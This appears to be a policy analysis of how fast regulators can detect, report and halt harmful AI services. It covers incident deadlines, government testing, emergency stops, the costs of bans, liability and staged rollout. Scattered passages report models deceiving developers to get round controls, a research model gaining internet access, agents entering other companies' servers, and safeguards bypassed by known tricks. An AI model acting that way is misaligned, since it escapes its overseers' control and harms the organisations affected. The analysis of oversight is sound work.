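A regulator can act on a problem inside a company only after hearing about it. The EU, California and New York now have rules on how soon a developer must report.

| Rule | Deadline for the first report | Recipient | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 | "Without undue delay" | AI Office | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| EU code of practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | AI Office | Voluntary |
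| California, SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, a suitable authority such as the police | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Applies from 1 January 2027 |

The code of practice sets specific deadlines where the act uses only a vague phrase. Most of the relevant developers have signed it, including OpenAI and Anthropic, though Meta refused. The deadlines run from when the developer learns that its model was involved in an incident. Until the incident is resolved, the developer must send an update at least every four weeks, and it must file a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

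Under all these rules, the company first decides whether something counts as an incident. California's definition is narrow. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law sets at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. It covers stolen or altered weights and loss of control only if someone is killed or injured. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, but only outside a test designed to provoke this and only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. An agent that breaks into another company's servers without hurting anyone might fit none of these categories. New York's law, as amended this year, largely follows California's definitions, so its shorter deadline would not help in such a case. The EU code's five-day category for cybersecurity breaches fits this case much better.

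Anthropic notified the affected organisations four days after it halted its evaluations. A report to the AI Office on the same day would have met the five-day limit, counted from the halt. The public record does not show whether Anthropic sent one.

OpenAI's handling of a separate episode, involving a wiki in Graz, Austria, looks worse. The company confirmed on 5 September that its agents had used the site, and two days later the Commission said that OpenAI had filed an incident report. But Cornelißen cites reporting that OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks. Regnier would not say when the report had arrived. Without that date, outsiders cannot tell whether the deadlines are working.

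Neither state law sets a deadline for authorities to act on a report. California's emergency office can't order a developer to stop anything, but the state's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. Congress may also override both laws. A House discussion draft that circulated in June would block state rules on AI development for three years, according to Mills.

### Testing before release

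Government testers could learn about a model's dangerous abilities before the public gets it. Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, test new models for abilities such as hacking or helping with biological weapons. The testing is done under voluntary agreements, so any developer can refuse.

The US and UK AI Safety Institutes first tested a model together in autumn 2024, when they evaluated an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic gave both institutes early access and released the model on 22 October, four weeks before they published their findings. In most cases, publicly known tricks got past the safeguards that the US institute tested. Anthropic could use the results, but the release did not depend on them.

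Access can also come late. In 2025 Google let the British institute test Gemini 2.5 Pro only after releasing it, *Time* reported. Sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking a promise it had made at an international summit in Seoul the year before. The promise was voluntary, so Google faced no penalty.

The EU's arrangement started the same way. Anthropic offered access to its Mythos model to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and by 10 September the agency was testing both Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Cornelißen. Since August the AI Office has been able to require access. A developer that refuses it under Article 92 risks a fine of 3% of turnover, which neither the British nor the American institute can impose. Developers must also tell the Commission when they know they are building one of the most advanced models, so the office should hear about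 a model before launch. However, the developer can launch before the evaluation is finished unless the office uses an interim measure or a restriction to delay it.

A bill in the US Senate would go part of the way. On 24 September Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, which would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department. Mills reports that the board would evaluate AI risks and set enforceable standards, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. One violation lasting a year could therefore cost up to about $91 million, which is a serious sum for a startup but one a leading developer might accept in order to be first. The bill's main effect would be to make voluntary standards mandatory. As of early October, the Senate had not scheduled a committee vote.

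The US government can also act quickly by blocking models. Cornelißen cites the American blocks on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June as an example of how quickly a model can become unavailable in Europe.

### Who can stop a training run?

Developers have acted much faster than any regulator. Anthropic halted all its cyber evaluations in the same week that OpenAI disclosed its incident. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models on 20 September, after a research model gained limited internet access, and resumed on 1 October. According to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), its frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

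The 35 seconds start when someone gives the order. Before that, someone has to notice the problem, judge it serious and have the authority to interrupt expensive work. OpenAI's staff can do all three in one building. But they also decide what counts as serious, how much to halt and when to resume, and they work for a company that is racing other developers. A regulator with the power to trigger the same system would not have that conflict of interest, but it would need several things that the AI Office does not have.

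The first is information as events happen. Even the shortest deadline in the EU code gives a developer two days. The Commission's procedural rules provide for "real or near real-time information" sent through a direct software connection, and let the Commission define how this works. They cover only the method of sending data, so the office would still have to demand the data under Article 91. It could ask for automatic alerts when, for example, a model in a closed test environment connects to the internet. The event that led to OpenAI's September pause would have set off such an alert.

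The Commission would also need legal power to halt a computing job. The powers in Article 93 and the interim measures mainly concern whether a model is available on the EU market. Keeping a model off the market does not stop an unreleased model from causing trouble during a test. The Commission could try to present a halt as a measure to reduce risk, but Article 93 requires an evaluation before such a measure. This approach would also raise the dispute over research.

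Even with a clear legal power, officials would not have time to write a reasoned order. They would have to agree with developers in advance on a short list of events that justify intervention, each with a fixed response, such as stopping one job or all jobs using a given model. A court could review the list before anyone used it, and the official on duty would only have to check whether a listed event had happened.

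Someone would then have to be on duty at all times. There are 168 hours in a week, so filling one seat around the clock takes between four and five people working normal hours, or five to six allowing for holidays and illness. Two seats would take about 11 people, nearly a third of the 36 that Stan counted. An office could share the work with ENISA or the developers' outside evaluators, but the person giving the order would need legal authority to give it.

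The regulator should probably not control a developer's shutdown switch directly. A direct connection would become a target for attack, because anyone who could forge the regulator's orders could shut down the company's work. It would be safer for the regulator to send an authenticated order to a named person at the company, who must carry it out within minutes and confirm it. Drills would show whether this works. OpenAI's system makes it easy to carry out the order, but other developers have no legal duty to build such a system.

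Another difficulty is that most frontier training takes place in data centres in the United States, where the Commission can't send inspectors to enforce a halt. It can only threaten fines and the loss of the European market, which may be enough for a company that wants to sell there. American authorities have jurisdiction over the data centres, but the state laws provide for reports and penalties rather than halts, and federal testing is voluntary.

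Finally, somebody has to decide when the work can resume. OpenAI made that decision itself after 11 days. A regulator that ordered a stop would have to check the repair before lifting the order, and would probably need access to the model and the test environment. The procedural rules allow the Commission to request access, but the office must first consult the AI Board and then give the developer time to provide it. Unless the office arranged this beforehand, a halt that took effect in seconds could last for weeks while its staff waited for access.

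## What do early checks and emergency stops cost?

A government that halts an AI service also takes it away from people who were using it harmlessly. Italy's suspension of ChatGPT gave economists an unusual chance to measure that loss, because it came without warning, lasted four weeks and did not apply in neighbouring countries. Several teams treated it as a natural experiment, comparing changes in activity in Italy and similar countries over the same days and attributing the difference to the ban. This method works only if activity in Italy would otherwise have changed as it did in the other countries.

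### Four weeks without ChatGPT

The first estimate appeared while the ban was still in force. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) followed about 8,200 programmers in Italy, Austria and France on GitHub, a website where developers store and share code. On the first two working days of the ban, Italians who listed an employer or other organisation were about half as likely as usual to publish a new version of a program, but they then returned to normal. The drop was small in absolute terms, because only about 2.4% of these users published a new version on a typical day, and its margin of error runs from roughly a tenth to nine-tenths. Italians who listed no organisation showed no clear change, and neither did broader measures of coding activity.

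The two economists thought programmers had lost the time looking for a way around the block. On Monday 3 April, Google searches for VPNs in Italy were 52 points higher, on a 100-point scale, than the economists estimated they would have been without the ban. Use of Tor's unlisted entry points, which are harder to block, was about 9% higher over the week.

A year later, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) replaced this paper with a larger study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, which covered more than 36,000 users, added Spain, and compared four working days before the ban with four after it. Overall output did not change significantly, although Italians were about a third less likely to close a reported bug or request on a given day. Programmers with newer accounts were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two days, and project owners accepted more of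 their code. Kreitmeir and Raschky suspect that ChatGPT's wrong answers had been slowing beginners down, but they can't rule out that ChatGPT was simply distracting them.

Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, found a clearer loss over a longer period. They tracked 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal for 16 weeks, including the whole ban. Losing ChatGPT cut Italians' coding activity by 6.4% and their use of programming languages new to them by 8.4%. The average Italian in the data made about six contributions a week, so the loss was about one and a half contributions per person over the four-week ban. In this study ChatGPT helped beginners' output most, the opposite of what Kreitmeir and Raschky found.

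Bonabi and colleagues argue that four days is too short to judge work that goes through rounds of design, testing and feedback. The criticism is fair, but a longer window also gives unrelated events more time to affect the countries differently. France, for example, had nationwide strikes over pensions for much of that spring. Both studies cover only public projects. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that also runs on OpenAI's technology, kept working in Italy throughout.

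The largest estimate comes from the stock market. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) paired 228 listed Italian firms with 228 similar ones elsewhere in the EU and in Britain. During the ban, shares of Italian firms in the industries most exposed to AI (information and professional services) did about 9% worse than those of their counterparts. Smaller and younger firms also did worse than larger and older ones. The Italian market as a whole did not move measurably.

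A month without ChatGPT is far too short to explain a 9% fall in share prices. If a firm's shares are worth 20 times its yearly profit, losing a month's profit would lower their value by only about 0.4%. Investors must have expected a longer disruption or been reacting to other news about these firms. The shares had not recovered two months after ChatGPT returned, which the authors think may reflect doubts about how Italy would regulate AI in future.

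The journal version, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), focuses on financial analysts. During the ban, analysts in Italy issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same firms, and forecasts became less accurate.

None of these studies measures what ordinary users lost. If each of ChatGPT's 1.8 million monthly users in Italy valued the month at $20, the price of a subscription, the total would be roughly $36 million, or about 60 cents per resident. The true figure is probably lower because most users had chosen the free version over paying $20, though a few people who relied on ChatGPT for work may have lost much more.

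### What losing access costs now

The Italian studies cover AI use in early 2023, when ChatGPT was four months old. People now rely on these tools for much more of their work.

Outages provide newer evidence. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, compared 5,868 failures of AI services in 2025 and 2026 with the activity of automated traders on Ethereum. Ethereum is a public blockchain that records both new trading programs and their trades. On the day of an eight-hour outage, the number of traders releasing new programs fell to about two-thirds of normal. It was still that low two days later and rebounded on the third day. Programs already looking for price differences between exchanges kept trading at their usual rate. Wu cannot see which traders use AI and infers it from the timing. These traders are also a very specialised group.

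A smaller study shows how losing access affects individuals. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked ten heavy users in South Korea to go without chatbots for four working days. The participants put off tasks, settled for lower-quality work and misjudged how long things would take, but some felt the results were more their own. Ten volunteers can't show how common such dependence is. The study may also understate how dependent users are, since one student said she would not have taken part if she'd had a coding assignment that week.

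The harm from an emergency stop also depends on what people can switch to. A US government order made Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 unavailable to all customers from 12 June to 1 July 2026, but the company's next-best model, Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) compares Fable 5 users' accepted code before, during and after the suspension with that of developers who had never used the model. Opus 4.8 scored almost 11 points lower than Fable 5 on a standard coding test, but, as the title indicates, the higher score did not lead to more finished work.

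A regulator can probably stop one of several similar services without disrupting users much, even if they depend heavily on AI. South Korea's "AI for All" will have three operators, so the government could suspend one and send its users to the other two. Switching will be harder once the services act as agents, because a user's half-finished application may not transfer from one company's assistant to another's.

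### Services that reached Europe late

Checks before launch instead make people wait for a service they might have found useful. Companies often blame European rules for such delays. In three well-known cases, the dates show how much of the wait came after a regulator objected.

| Service | First wide release | EU release | Days | Reason for the wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard | 21 March 2023, US and Britain | 13 July 2023 | 114 | Google's choice for about 84 days, then objections from Ireland's Data Protection Commission for about 30 |
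| Meta AI | 18 April 2024, US and over a dozen other countries | 20 March 2025 | 336 | Meta's choice, after the Irish commission questioned its training plans |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | 28 October 2024, US and others | 31 March 2025 | 154 | Apple's choice, citing the EU's Digital Markets Act |

A regulator directly caused only the last month of Google's wait, and that month probably did Europeans little harm because they could use ChatGPT in the meantime.

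In June 2024, Meta paused its plans to train AI on Europeans' posts. It said that without this data it could offer them only a second-rate assistant, and it delayed launching Meta AI in Europe. It launched the assistant there in March 2025, ten weeks before it began training on those posts, so the missing data had not made a launch impossible. Between the pause and the launch, the EU's data protection authorities had given their opinion on AI models, which may have made Meta more confident that regulators would not intervene.

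Apple said that the Digital Markets Act, which makes the largest platforms open up to rivals' products, could force it to weaken its users' security. The European Commission had not told Apple to hold anything back. Europeans with a recent Mac could use the same features in English from October, because Apple's duties under the act did not cover the Mac. The update that brought the features to European iPhones also added French, German, Italian and Spanish, so many Europeans would have had to wait for a version in their own language anyway.

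Regulation can cause some of the delays that companies choose, because a firm facing a large fine may hold a product back without being told to. But a company also gains politically when customers blame the law for a commercial decision, so its account of a delay is weak evidence that the law caused it.

### Stopping a safe service or letting a harmful one run

A regulator that is unsure about a service might stop a safe one, depriving users of its benefits, or let a harmful one run, and people get hurt. Suppose a harmful service does H of damage a day, and a safe one brings C of benefit a day that users can't get elsewhere. If p is the probability that the service is harmful, stopping it has the lower expected loss when pH is greater than (1 − p)C, or p is greater than C/(C + H). If the daily damage would be nine times the daily benefit, the regulator should stop the service when p is above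 10%.

Drug regulators have argued about this balance for decades. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman estimated that a 1962 law, which made American companies prove that a drug worked, had cut the number of new drugs by more than half. He concluded that patients had lost more from missing good drugs than they gained from avoiding useless ones. Allowing a harmful drug onto the market can be just as serious an error. The painkiller Vioxx was on sale for more than five years before Merck withdrew it in 2004 because a trial had shown that it raised the risk of heart attacks.

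In 1992 Congress let the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) charge drug companies fees to pay for more reviewers, and in return the agency accepted target dates for its reviews. A team led by the economist Tomas Philipson estimated in 2008 that the faster approvals had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, against at most 56,000 lost to drugs that companies later withdrew. The same year, Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs approved just before a deadline had more safety problems afterwards. More reviewers can reduce both delays and unsafe approvals, but if an agency has too few, a deadline may only replace delays with unsafe approvals.

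The comparison with drugs fails in several ways. A company can change a chatbot for every user overnight, so a mistaken approval need last only until someone notices the problem. A ten-month review is tolerable for a drug that can stay on sale for decades, but an AI model could be out of date before a similar review ended. A drug trial tests whether one product treats one condition, while people use a general chatbot for almost anything.

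Fast withdrawal doesn't help with harm that nobody notices, though. Heart attacks are common, so doctors could not tell from their own patients that Vioxx was causing extra ones. A chatbot that slightly worsened millions of medical decisions would be just as hard to spot without a controlled comparison. Fast withdrawal also doesn't undo harm already done, such as the harm from Grok's images.

Drug officials have usually had more to fear from approving a bad drug than from delaying a good one, because patients who die waiting rarely make the news. Regulators of a popular chatbot can face the opposite pressure, because millions of people notice a block on the first day, while the harm from leaving the service up may be spread thinly and hard to trace. Within days of Italy's order, Deputy Prime Minister Matteo Salvini said he hoped ChatGPT would return as soon as possible because many companies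 and young people were using it for work. By contrast, governments that blocked Grok had little reason to fear a backlash, since anyone could see the images and many of the victims were identifiable.

### Acting on thin evidence

The American order of June 2026 was the fastest emergency stop, and it shows how haste can harm the government. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June with safeguards to keep the public from using its hacking skills, but researchers at Amazon found a way round them. According to *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026), Amazon's chief executive mentioned this to White House officials on 11 June, during a call about something else. The next day the administration told Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and the Commerce Department gave it 90 minutes. The government then barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5. Anthropic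 said this forced it to withdraw both models from everyone, three days after Fable 5's release.

Anthropic later confirmed the flaw. But according to an article on Mondaq, the company called it narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. The article describes the order as the first known American use of export controls against a particular AI model. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal paper, notes that the order is unpublished and its legal basis unstated. The order drew a wave of criticism within two days, AFP reported in *US order cutting access to Anthropic's AI models sparks criticism* (2026). The administration had also been fighting with Anthropic over a Pentagon contract, and without published reasons, outsiders could not tell how far that dispute had influenced the order.

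The US government gained concessions by imposing the controls. It lifted them on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. Mythos 5 came back only for US organisations the government had approved, and OpenAI agreed to limit its own next model at the administration's request, according to AP's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). But foreign customers had seen that Washington could cut them off. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) concludes from the episode that a government can withdraw a commercially supplied model at any time, without notice.

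Acting quickly has so far hurt European regulators less than one might expect. In the cases of ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Meta and X, there is no public record of a court striking down the regulator's first step. Italy's Garante lost in court only over its final decision on ChatGPT, which came too late. This record may make regulators' early actions look more legally sound than they were, because companies that wanted to keep operating had good reason to negotiate instead of suing.

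Savat (2023) reports in *A cautionary tale* that Jeremy Bertomeu, who led the stock-market study, criticised the Garante for acting without consulting those affected or weighing costs and benefits. A public consultation would defeat the purpose of an urgent order. But the Garante could have published a short cost estimate within the four weeks, while it was negotiating the terms of ChatGPT's return, and used it to decide how long to keep the order in place.

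### Is a short order cheap?

Defenders of urgent orders reply that a short, reversible stop does less harm than a long ban and protects people better than a fine that comes years later. They assume that the loss grows with each day and ends when the service returns. The evidence supports this only in part. The 6.4% drop that Bonabi and colleagues found is an average over the whole ban, so a shorter ban should have done less harm. The traders Wu studied also caught up quickly after an outage.

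The 2023 GitHub study supports the opposite conclusion. If developers lose their time in the first two days, while they look for a substitute, a two-day order wastes as much of their time as a four-week one. Regulators should then avoid switching a service off and on again, and give a few days' notice when the harm allows it. Share prices stayed down after the ban ended, which is harder to reconcile with a temporary stop being cheap. If the authors are right that investors feared future rules, a regulator could limit the damage by stating at the start what would end the order. The Garante published its conditions within two weeks of its order, but the American government published none with its June order.

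The short order still looks better than the alternatives, though. A late fine takes nothing away from users, but it leaves them with the unaltered service for years. An open-ended order, like Italy's against DeepSeek, prolongs the loss to users and sets no date for a review.

The narrowest emergency stops have disrupted users the least. X's users lost nothing when Ireland halted AI training on their posts, and when Korea paused new downloads of DeepSeek, people who already had the app could keep using it.

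## What response speed does oversight of advanced AI require?

Even the narrowest stop has to come in time, and how soon depends on how much harm the service does while it runs. A rough estimate of that harm is the number of times the service harms someone per day of use, multiplied by the days of use before the stop.

### An illustrative model

One person using a service for one day makes one user-day. Response time, T, runs here from launch and has three parts:

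- detection, until the regulator knows about the problem;
- decision, until it issues an order or the company agrees to act;
- compliance, until the service changes.

The harm done by day T is the number of user-days so far, multiplied by the number of serious harms per user-day.

In a hypothetical example, a service grows at a constant rate to 20 million users in 60 days and then stays at that size. It causes one serious harm, such as a hospital stay after bad medical advice, per 100,000 user-days. On day t of the growth phase it has 20 million × t/60 users, so the user-days up to day T add up to 20 million × T²/120, which means about 1.67 × T² harms. After day 60 the service causes 200 harms a day, and the total is 6,000 + 200 × (T − 60).

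| Day of the stop | User-days so far | Serious harms |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17 million | 167 |
| 24 | 96 million | 960 |
| 60 | 600 million | 6,000 |
| 120 | 1.8 billion | 18,000 |
| 583 | 11.1 billion | 110,600 |

We assume that a regulator that does nothing until its final decision acts on day 583, because Italy ruled on ChatGPT 583 days after its urgent order against it.

Keeping total harms under 1,000 means stopping the service by about day 24. That deadline would fall before day 8 if harms were ten times as frequent, and on day 80 if they were one-tenth as frequent. A service that launches to 20 million existing users, as one inside a messaging app might, reaches 1,000 harms on day 5.

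Limiting the number of users also greatly reduces harm. If the company admits only 200,000 people for the first 30 days, they accumulate 6 million user-days and suffer 60 harms, compared with 1,500 in the same month without the cap.

### Detection decides most of it

Italy's Garante issued its order ten days after ChatGPT's data leak, and OpenAI complied a day later. If the regulator of the hypothetical service also needed 11 days to reach a decision and obtain compliance, the outcome would depend on when it noticed the problem.

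| Day of detection | Day of the stop | Serious harms |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 202 |
| 13 | 24 | 960 |
| 30 | 41 | 2,800 |
| 60 | 71 | 8,200 |
| 110 | 121 | 18,200 |

The ChatGPT leak happened 110 days after launch. A regulator that starts then and cuts its decision time from ten days to five prevents 1,000 of 18,200 harms. If it still takes ten days to decide but notices the problem on day 55, it prevents 11,000.

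Complaints are a slow way to detect harm. Suppose one harm in ten is reported to the regulator, and it needs ten reports to recognise a pattern. It will have them after 100 harms, on about day 8, and can stop the service on day 19, after about 590 harms. If only one harm in 100 is reported, 1,000 people will have suffered serious harm before the regulator has ten reports, and it will already have missed the limit, however fast it then decides.

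A regulator therefore gains more from finding problems itself than from writing orders faster. Some problems, like those the Garante objected to in ChatGPT, are visible from the day of launch. The earliest evidence of the others is usually in the developer's logs, so deadlines for reporting incidents are very important.

### Harms that do not fit the model

The model assumes that harms occur at a steady rate and stop when the service stops. For four kinds of harm, one of these assumptions is false.

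Some harm from AI cannot be undone, because copies of an image keep circulating after the service changes. At an estimated 273,000 sexualised images a day, Grok passed 1,000 in a little over five minutes, and it made its first 1,000 images of children in about 11 hours. No authority can respond in minutes, so a response after launch can protect people from later images but comes too late for those in the first ones. Only a filter inside the product is fast enough to protect them.

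Suppose a service causes an average of one disaster, such as an attack with an engineered pathogen, per 10 billion user-days. With the growth described above, the chance that a disaster has happened is about 6% by day 60 and 49% after a year. Counting harms gives the regulator no warning, because the count stays at zero until the disaster. The amount of use is also a poor measure of the risk, since one determined person can do the damage. A response after launch is fast enough only if a near miss comes first, someone recognises it, and the service is stopped before a second attempt.

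Some effects of a deployment take years to show. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) describes risks that come from a model's spread and that nobody can predict by testing the model alone. In a monoculture, for example, so many people and firms rely on one model that its subtle flaws turn up everywhere. If a regulator needs three years to notice such an effect in the hypothetical service, more than 200,000 people will already have suffered, and deciding in one day instead of ten would spare only 1,800 more. A study that starts at launch would help much more than a faster decision.

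Once a developer publishes a model's weights, as DeepSeek did with R1, an order to the developer does not reach the copies people have already downloaded, so it cannot bring those copies into compliance, however quickly it is issued. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* adds that nobody can detect misuse or enforce safeguards when a model runs on local hardware. Regulators can therefore act in time only before the weights are published.

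### Lawsuits after harm, or rules before it

If early rules are hard to write and late orders miss the worst harms, one answer is to let companies launch freely and make them pay for what goes wrong. Economists call this liability. The prospect of paying should make a company careful without any regulator having to act quickly. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four things that determine whether it works better than rules:

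- **Knowledge of the risk.** Liability leaves the choice of precautions to the company, which is sensible if it understands the risk better than officials do. That is usually true of a chatbot's everyday mistakes. It is less true of pathogens and weapons, on which governments have the experts and the secrets.
- **Ability to pay.** A company cannot lose more than it owns, so the threat of damages stops growing once the harm exceeds its assets.
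- **The chance of escaping a lawsuit.** Victims may not know what harmed them, or may be unable to prove it.
- **Administrative costs.** Courts have work to do only when harm has happened, while a regulator has to examine harmless products as well.

The invented service shows how the third factor weakens liability. If each serious harm is valued at $50,000, the total reaches $5.5 billion by day 583. If one victim in 20 sues and wins, the company pays $277 million, possibly years later. Liability therefore gives it a reason to prevent only a twentieth of the damage.

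Shavell concluded that ordinary accidents should be handled mainly through liability, and that serious hazards to health or the environment need direct rules. Most of a chatbot's errors resemble ordinary accidents, while a catastrophe, or a harm spread too thinly for anyone to sue over, is closer to the serious hazards. The fourth factor, which normally favours liability, matters little for frontier models because a regulator would have only a handful of developers to examine. In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), he found that neither instrument is always better and that using both is generally advantageous. Regulators know too little to set perfect rules and companies escape part of their liability, so each instrument partly makes up for the other's weaknesses.

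Shavell's four factors do not capture a further problem, which is that liability deters a developer only as much as the developer believes that harm will happen. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) shows that a tax on expected or actual harm fails when developers are more optimistic than the rest of society and the regulator cannot see what they believe. A developer that sincerely thinks its model is safe expects to pay almost nothing, so it launches too soon. The same logic applies to damages in court.

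Insurance could correct a company's optimism about its own risks, because an insurer sets the premium based on its own view of the risk and can require precautions before launch. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) calls insurance the "de facto conduit" of the liability system, which makes it the closest thing to an early check that liability offers. But Guerreiro and colleagues point out that major insurers have been trying to exclude AI from corporate policies. If they succeed, insurers will no longer provide that check.

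*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues for more attention to remedies after harm, because even careful checks before release cannot predict what a system will do once people use it in new settings. That is a good reason to have rules for both checks and remedies, but some of the harms described above cannot be remedied, and speed matters most for those.

### Too early or too late

In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma that still frames most of this debate. Early on, when a technology is easy to control, nobody knows enough about its harms to justify controlling it, but "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

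The invented service follows the same pattern. Stopping it on day 10 would affect 3.3 million people, but if one harm in 100 is reported to the regulator, the regulator would have only one or two reports by then. By day 60 it would have 60 reports, which is ample evidence, but a stop would take the service away from 20 million people.

A related idea, the pacing problem, is that a technology changes society faster than governments can legislate. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) applies both ideas to AI and notes that many risks of generative AI became apparent only after companies had deployed it widely. Courts face the problem too. According to an article on Lawfare, businesses build AI tools into their operations while judges work through lawsuits over AI, which can influence how the cases come out. The AI investment that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned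 for 2026 would rank 25th in the world if it were a national economy. A judge may hesitate to order a change that puts so much money at risk.

Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, thinks the quickest solution is "soft law", such as codes of conduct and private standards, which organisations can adopt and revise quickly but nobody can enforce directly. Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021) gives his example of stem cell research, where leading journals publish only work that follows agreed standards. He and a colleague also examined 634 soft-law programmes on AI and found that about two-thirds had no public mechanism to make sure they delivered. Soft law gets rules written sooner, but compliance depends on a separate sanction, which the journals had and most AI programmes lack.

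Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, would by contrast rather have the law lag behind technology. He describes a pattern from the printing press to ChatGPT in which people marvel at an invention, then fear it, then legislate, and the resulting rules protect established firms and soon go out of date. He thinks that general law on negligence, fraud and contract already covers most of what AI can do wrong, and that judges should adapt it case by case.

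Some evidence supports part of Dickinson's argument. Italy used the GDPR, a data protection law that predates ChatGPT, to stop the service within days, while Britain's Online Safety Act left images made in Grok's own app largely uncovered. Broad powers have adapted to new technology better than narrow ones. But the GDPR is a detailed statute enforced by a regulator, which is hardly the common law Dickinson has in mind. Judge-made law also needs a victim who can show harm and afford a lawyer. A court can grant an injunction quickly, but someone must first know enough to ask for one, and that knowledge is missing when harms are slow or hidden.

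*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) points out that Collingridge did not regard his dilemma as hopeless. Genus and Stirling list the remedies he proposed, most of which aim to make later correction easier. They include keeping several technical options open, choosing designs that tolerate mistakes, and limiting how deeply a technology becomes entrenched, none of which requires predicting what will go wrong. For a national chatbot, that could mean having several providers, records that users can move between them, and a way to reach a tax office or clinic without using the assistant.

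### Does a fast launch teach regulators more?

Some economists doubt that waiting reduces uncertainty. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes that harms show up only in real use, so a slow launch only delays the evidence. OpenAI's Sam Altman has similarly argued for releasing early, saying that the way to deal with the risks is to "ship product and learn".

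Gans's model has two periods. A technology brings benefit b in each period, and if it is harmful it also does damage d, which is larger than b. Let p be the probability that it is harmful and δ, a number below 1, the weight society gives to the second period. Then:

1. Full release in the first period brings b − pd on average.
2. If the technology is harmful, full release reveals this, and the regulator withdraws it. The second period brings nothing.
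3. If it is safe, which has probability 1 − p, the second period brings b.
4. Full release is therefore worthwhile if b − pd + δ(1 − p)b is positive, which means that p is below (1 + δ)b / (d + δb).

(The manuscript prints a minus sign in that last denominator, but the preceding line of the proof gives a plus.)

If the damage is nine times the benefit and δ is 0.9, release without the chance to learn is worthwhile only if the probability of harm is below 11%. The chance to learn raises that threshold to 19%. If society cannot reverse the release, however, an immediate full launch is best only when the probability is below about 6%, and Gans finds that a partial launch is better at somewhat higher probabilities.

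Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, reach a more cautious result by assuming that society learns about the risks over time. Adoption should then be gradual, and if the potential damage grows with the technology's productivity, faster technical progress is a reason to adopt it more slowly.

The right assumption depends on the type of harm. Government testers can measure how well a model hacks in a laboratory, so they can learn something useful if release is delayed by a few weeks, but no laboratory test can show what a companion chatbot does to lonely teenagers over a year. Gans has the better argument for harms of that second type, but his result also assumes that the regulator detects the harm by the end of the first period and stops the service at once. If either step takes years, a release that is reversible on paper is effectively irreversible, and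 the safe threshold drops towards 6%. Companies that want to launch early therefore have an interest in a fast regulator.

### Staged rollout

A staged rollout is meant to reveal a product's risks while exposing only some users to them. Guerreiro and colleagues describe a two-step rule. The regulator first decides whether a company may release its product to everyone or must test it on a limited number of users. After a test, the regulator uses the results to permit a wider release or withdraw the product. The rule's advantage over a tax is that the regulator does not need to know what the developer believes about the risk.

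In April 2026, Anthropic deliberately restricted the release of its Claude Mythos model, through Project Glasswing, to learn about risks to society, a step many people found implausible when the idea was first presented. But a company that sets its own limits can drop them when a competitor launches.

For the invented service, a schedule might admit 200,000 users for 30 days and 2 million for the next 30, before opening fully. That would reduce harms in the first 60 days from 6,000 to 660, but it would also reduce use by the same 89%, because each day of use carries the same risk in the model. The cap is worth the lost use only if someone learns enough during those 60 days to fix or stop the product before it grows.

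A test that relies on complaints could make a dangerous product look safe. The first stage should produce 60 serious harms, but if one in 100 is reported, the expected number of reports is 0.6, and there is a 55% chance of none. The company therefore has to ask its testers what happened and check a sample of their conversations, with their consent. Guerreiro and colleagues include the risk of missing a harm in their model, where a larger test is more likely to reveal the harm, up to a size at which it certainly will.

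Choosing the testers by lot from the people who apply also helps, because those still waiting form a comparison group. Researchers can then see whether users are sleeping worse or missing more benefit payments than similar people without access. A full launch leaves no such group. The comparison is probably the best available way to detect effects that take years to appear, but a 30-day stage will show only their early signs, so it should continue with a small group after the service opens.

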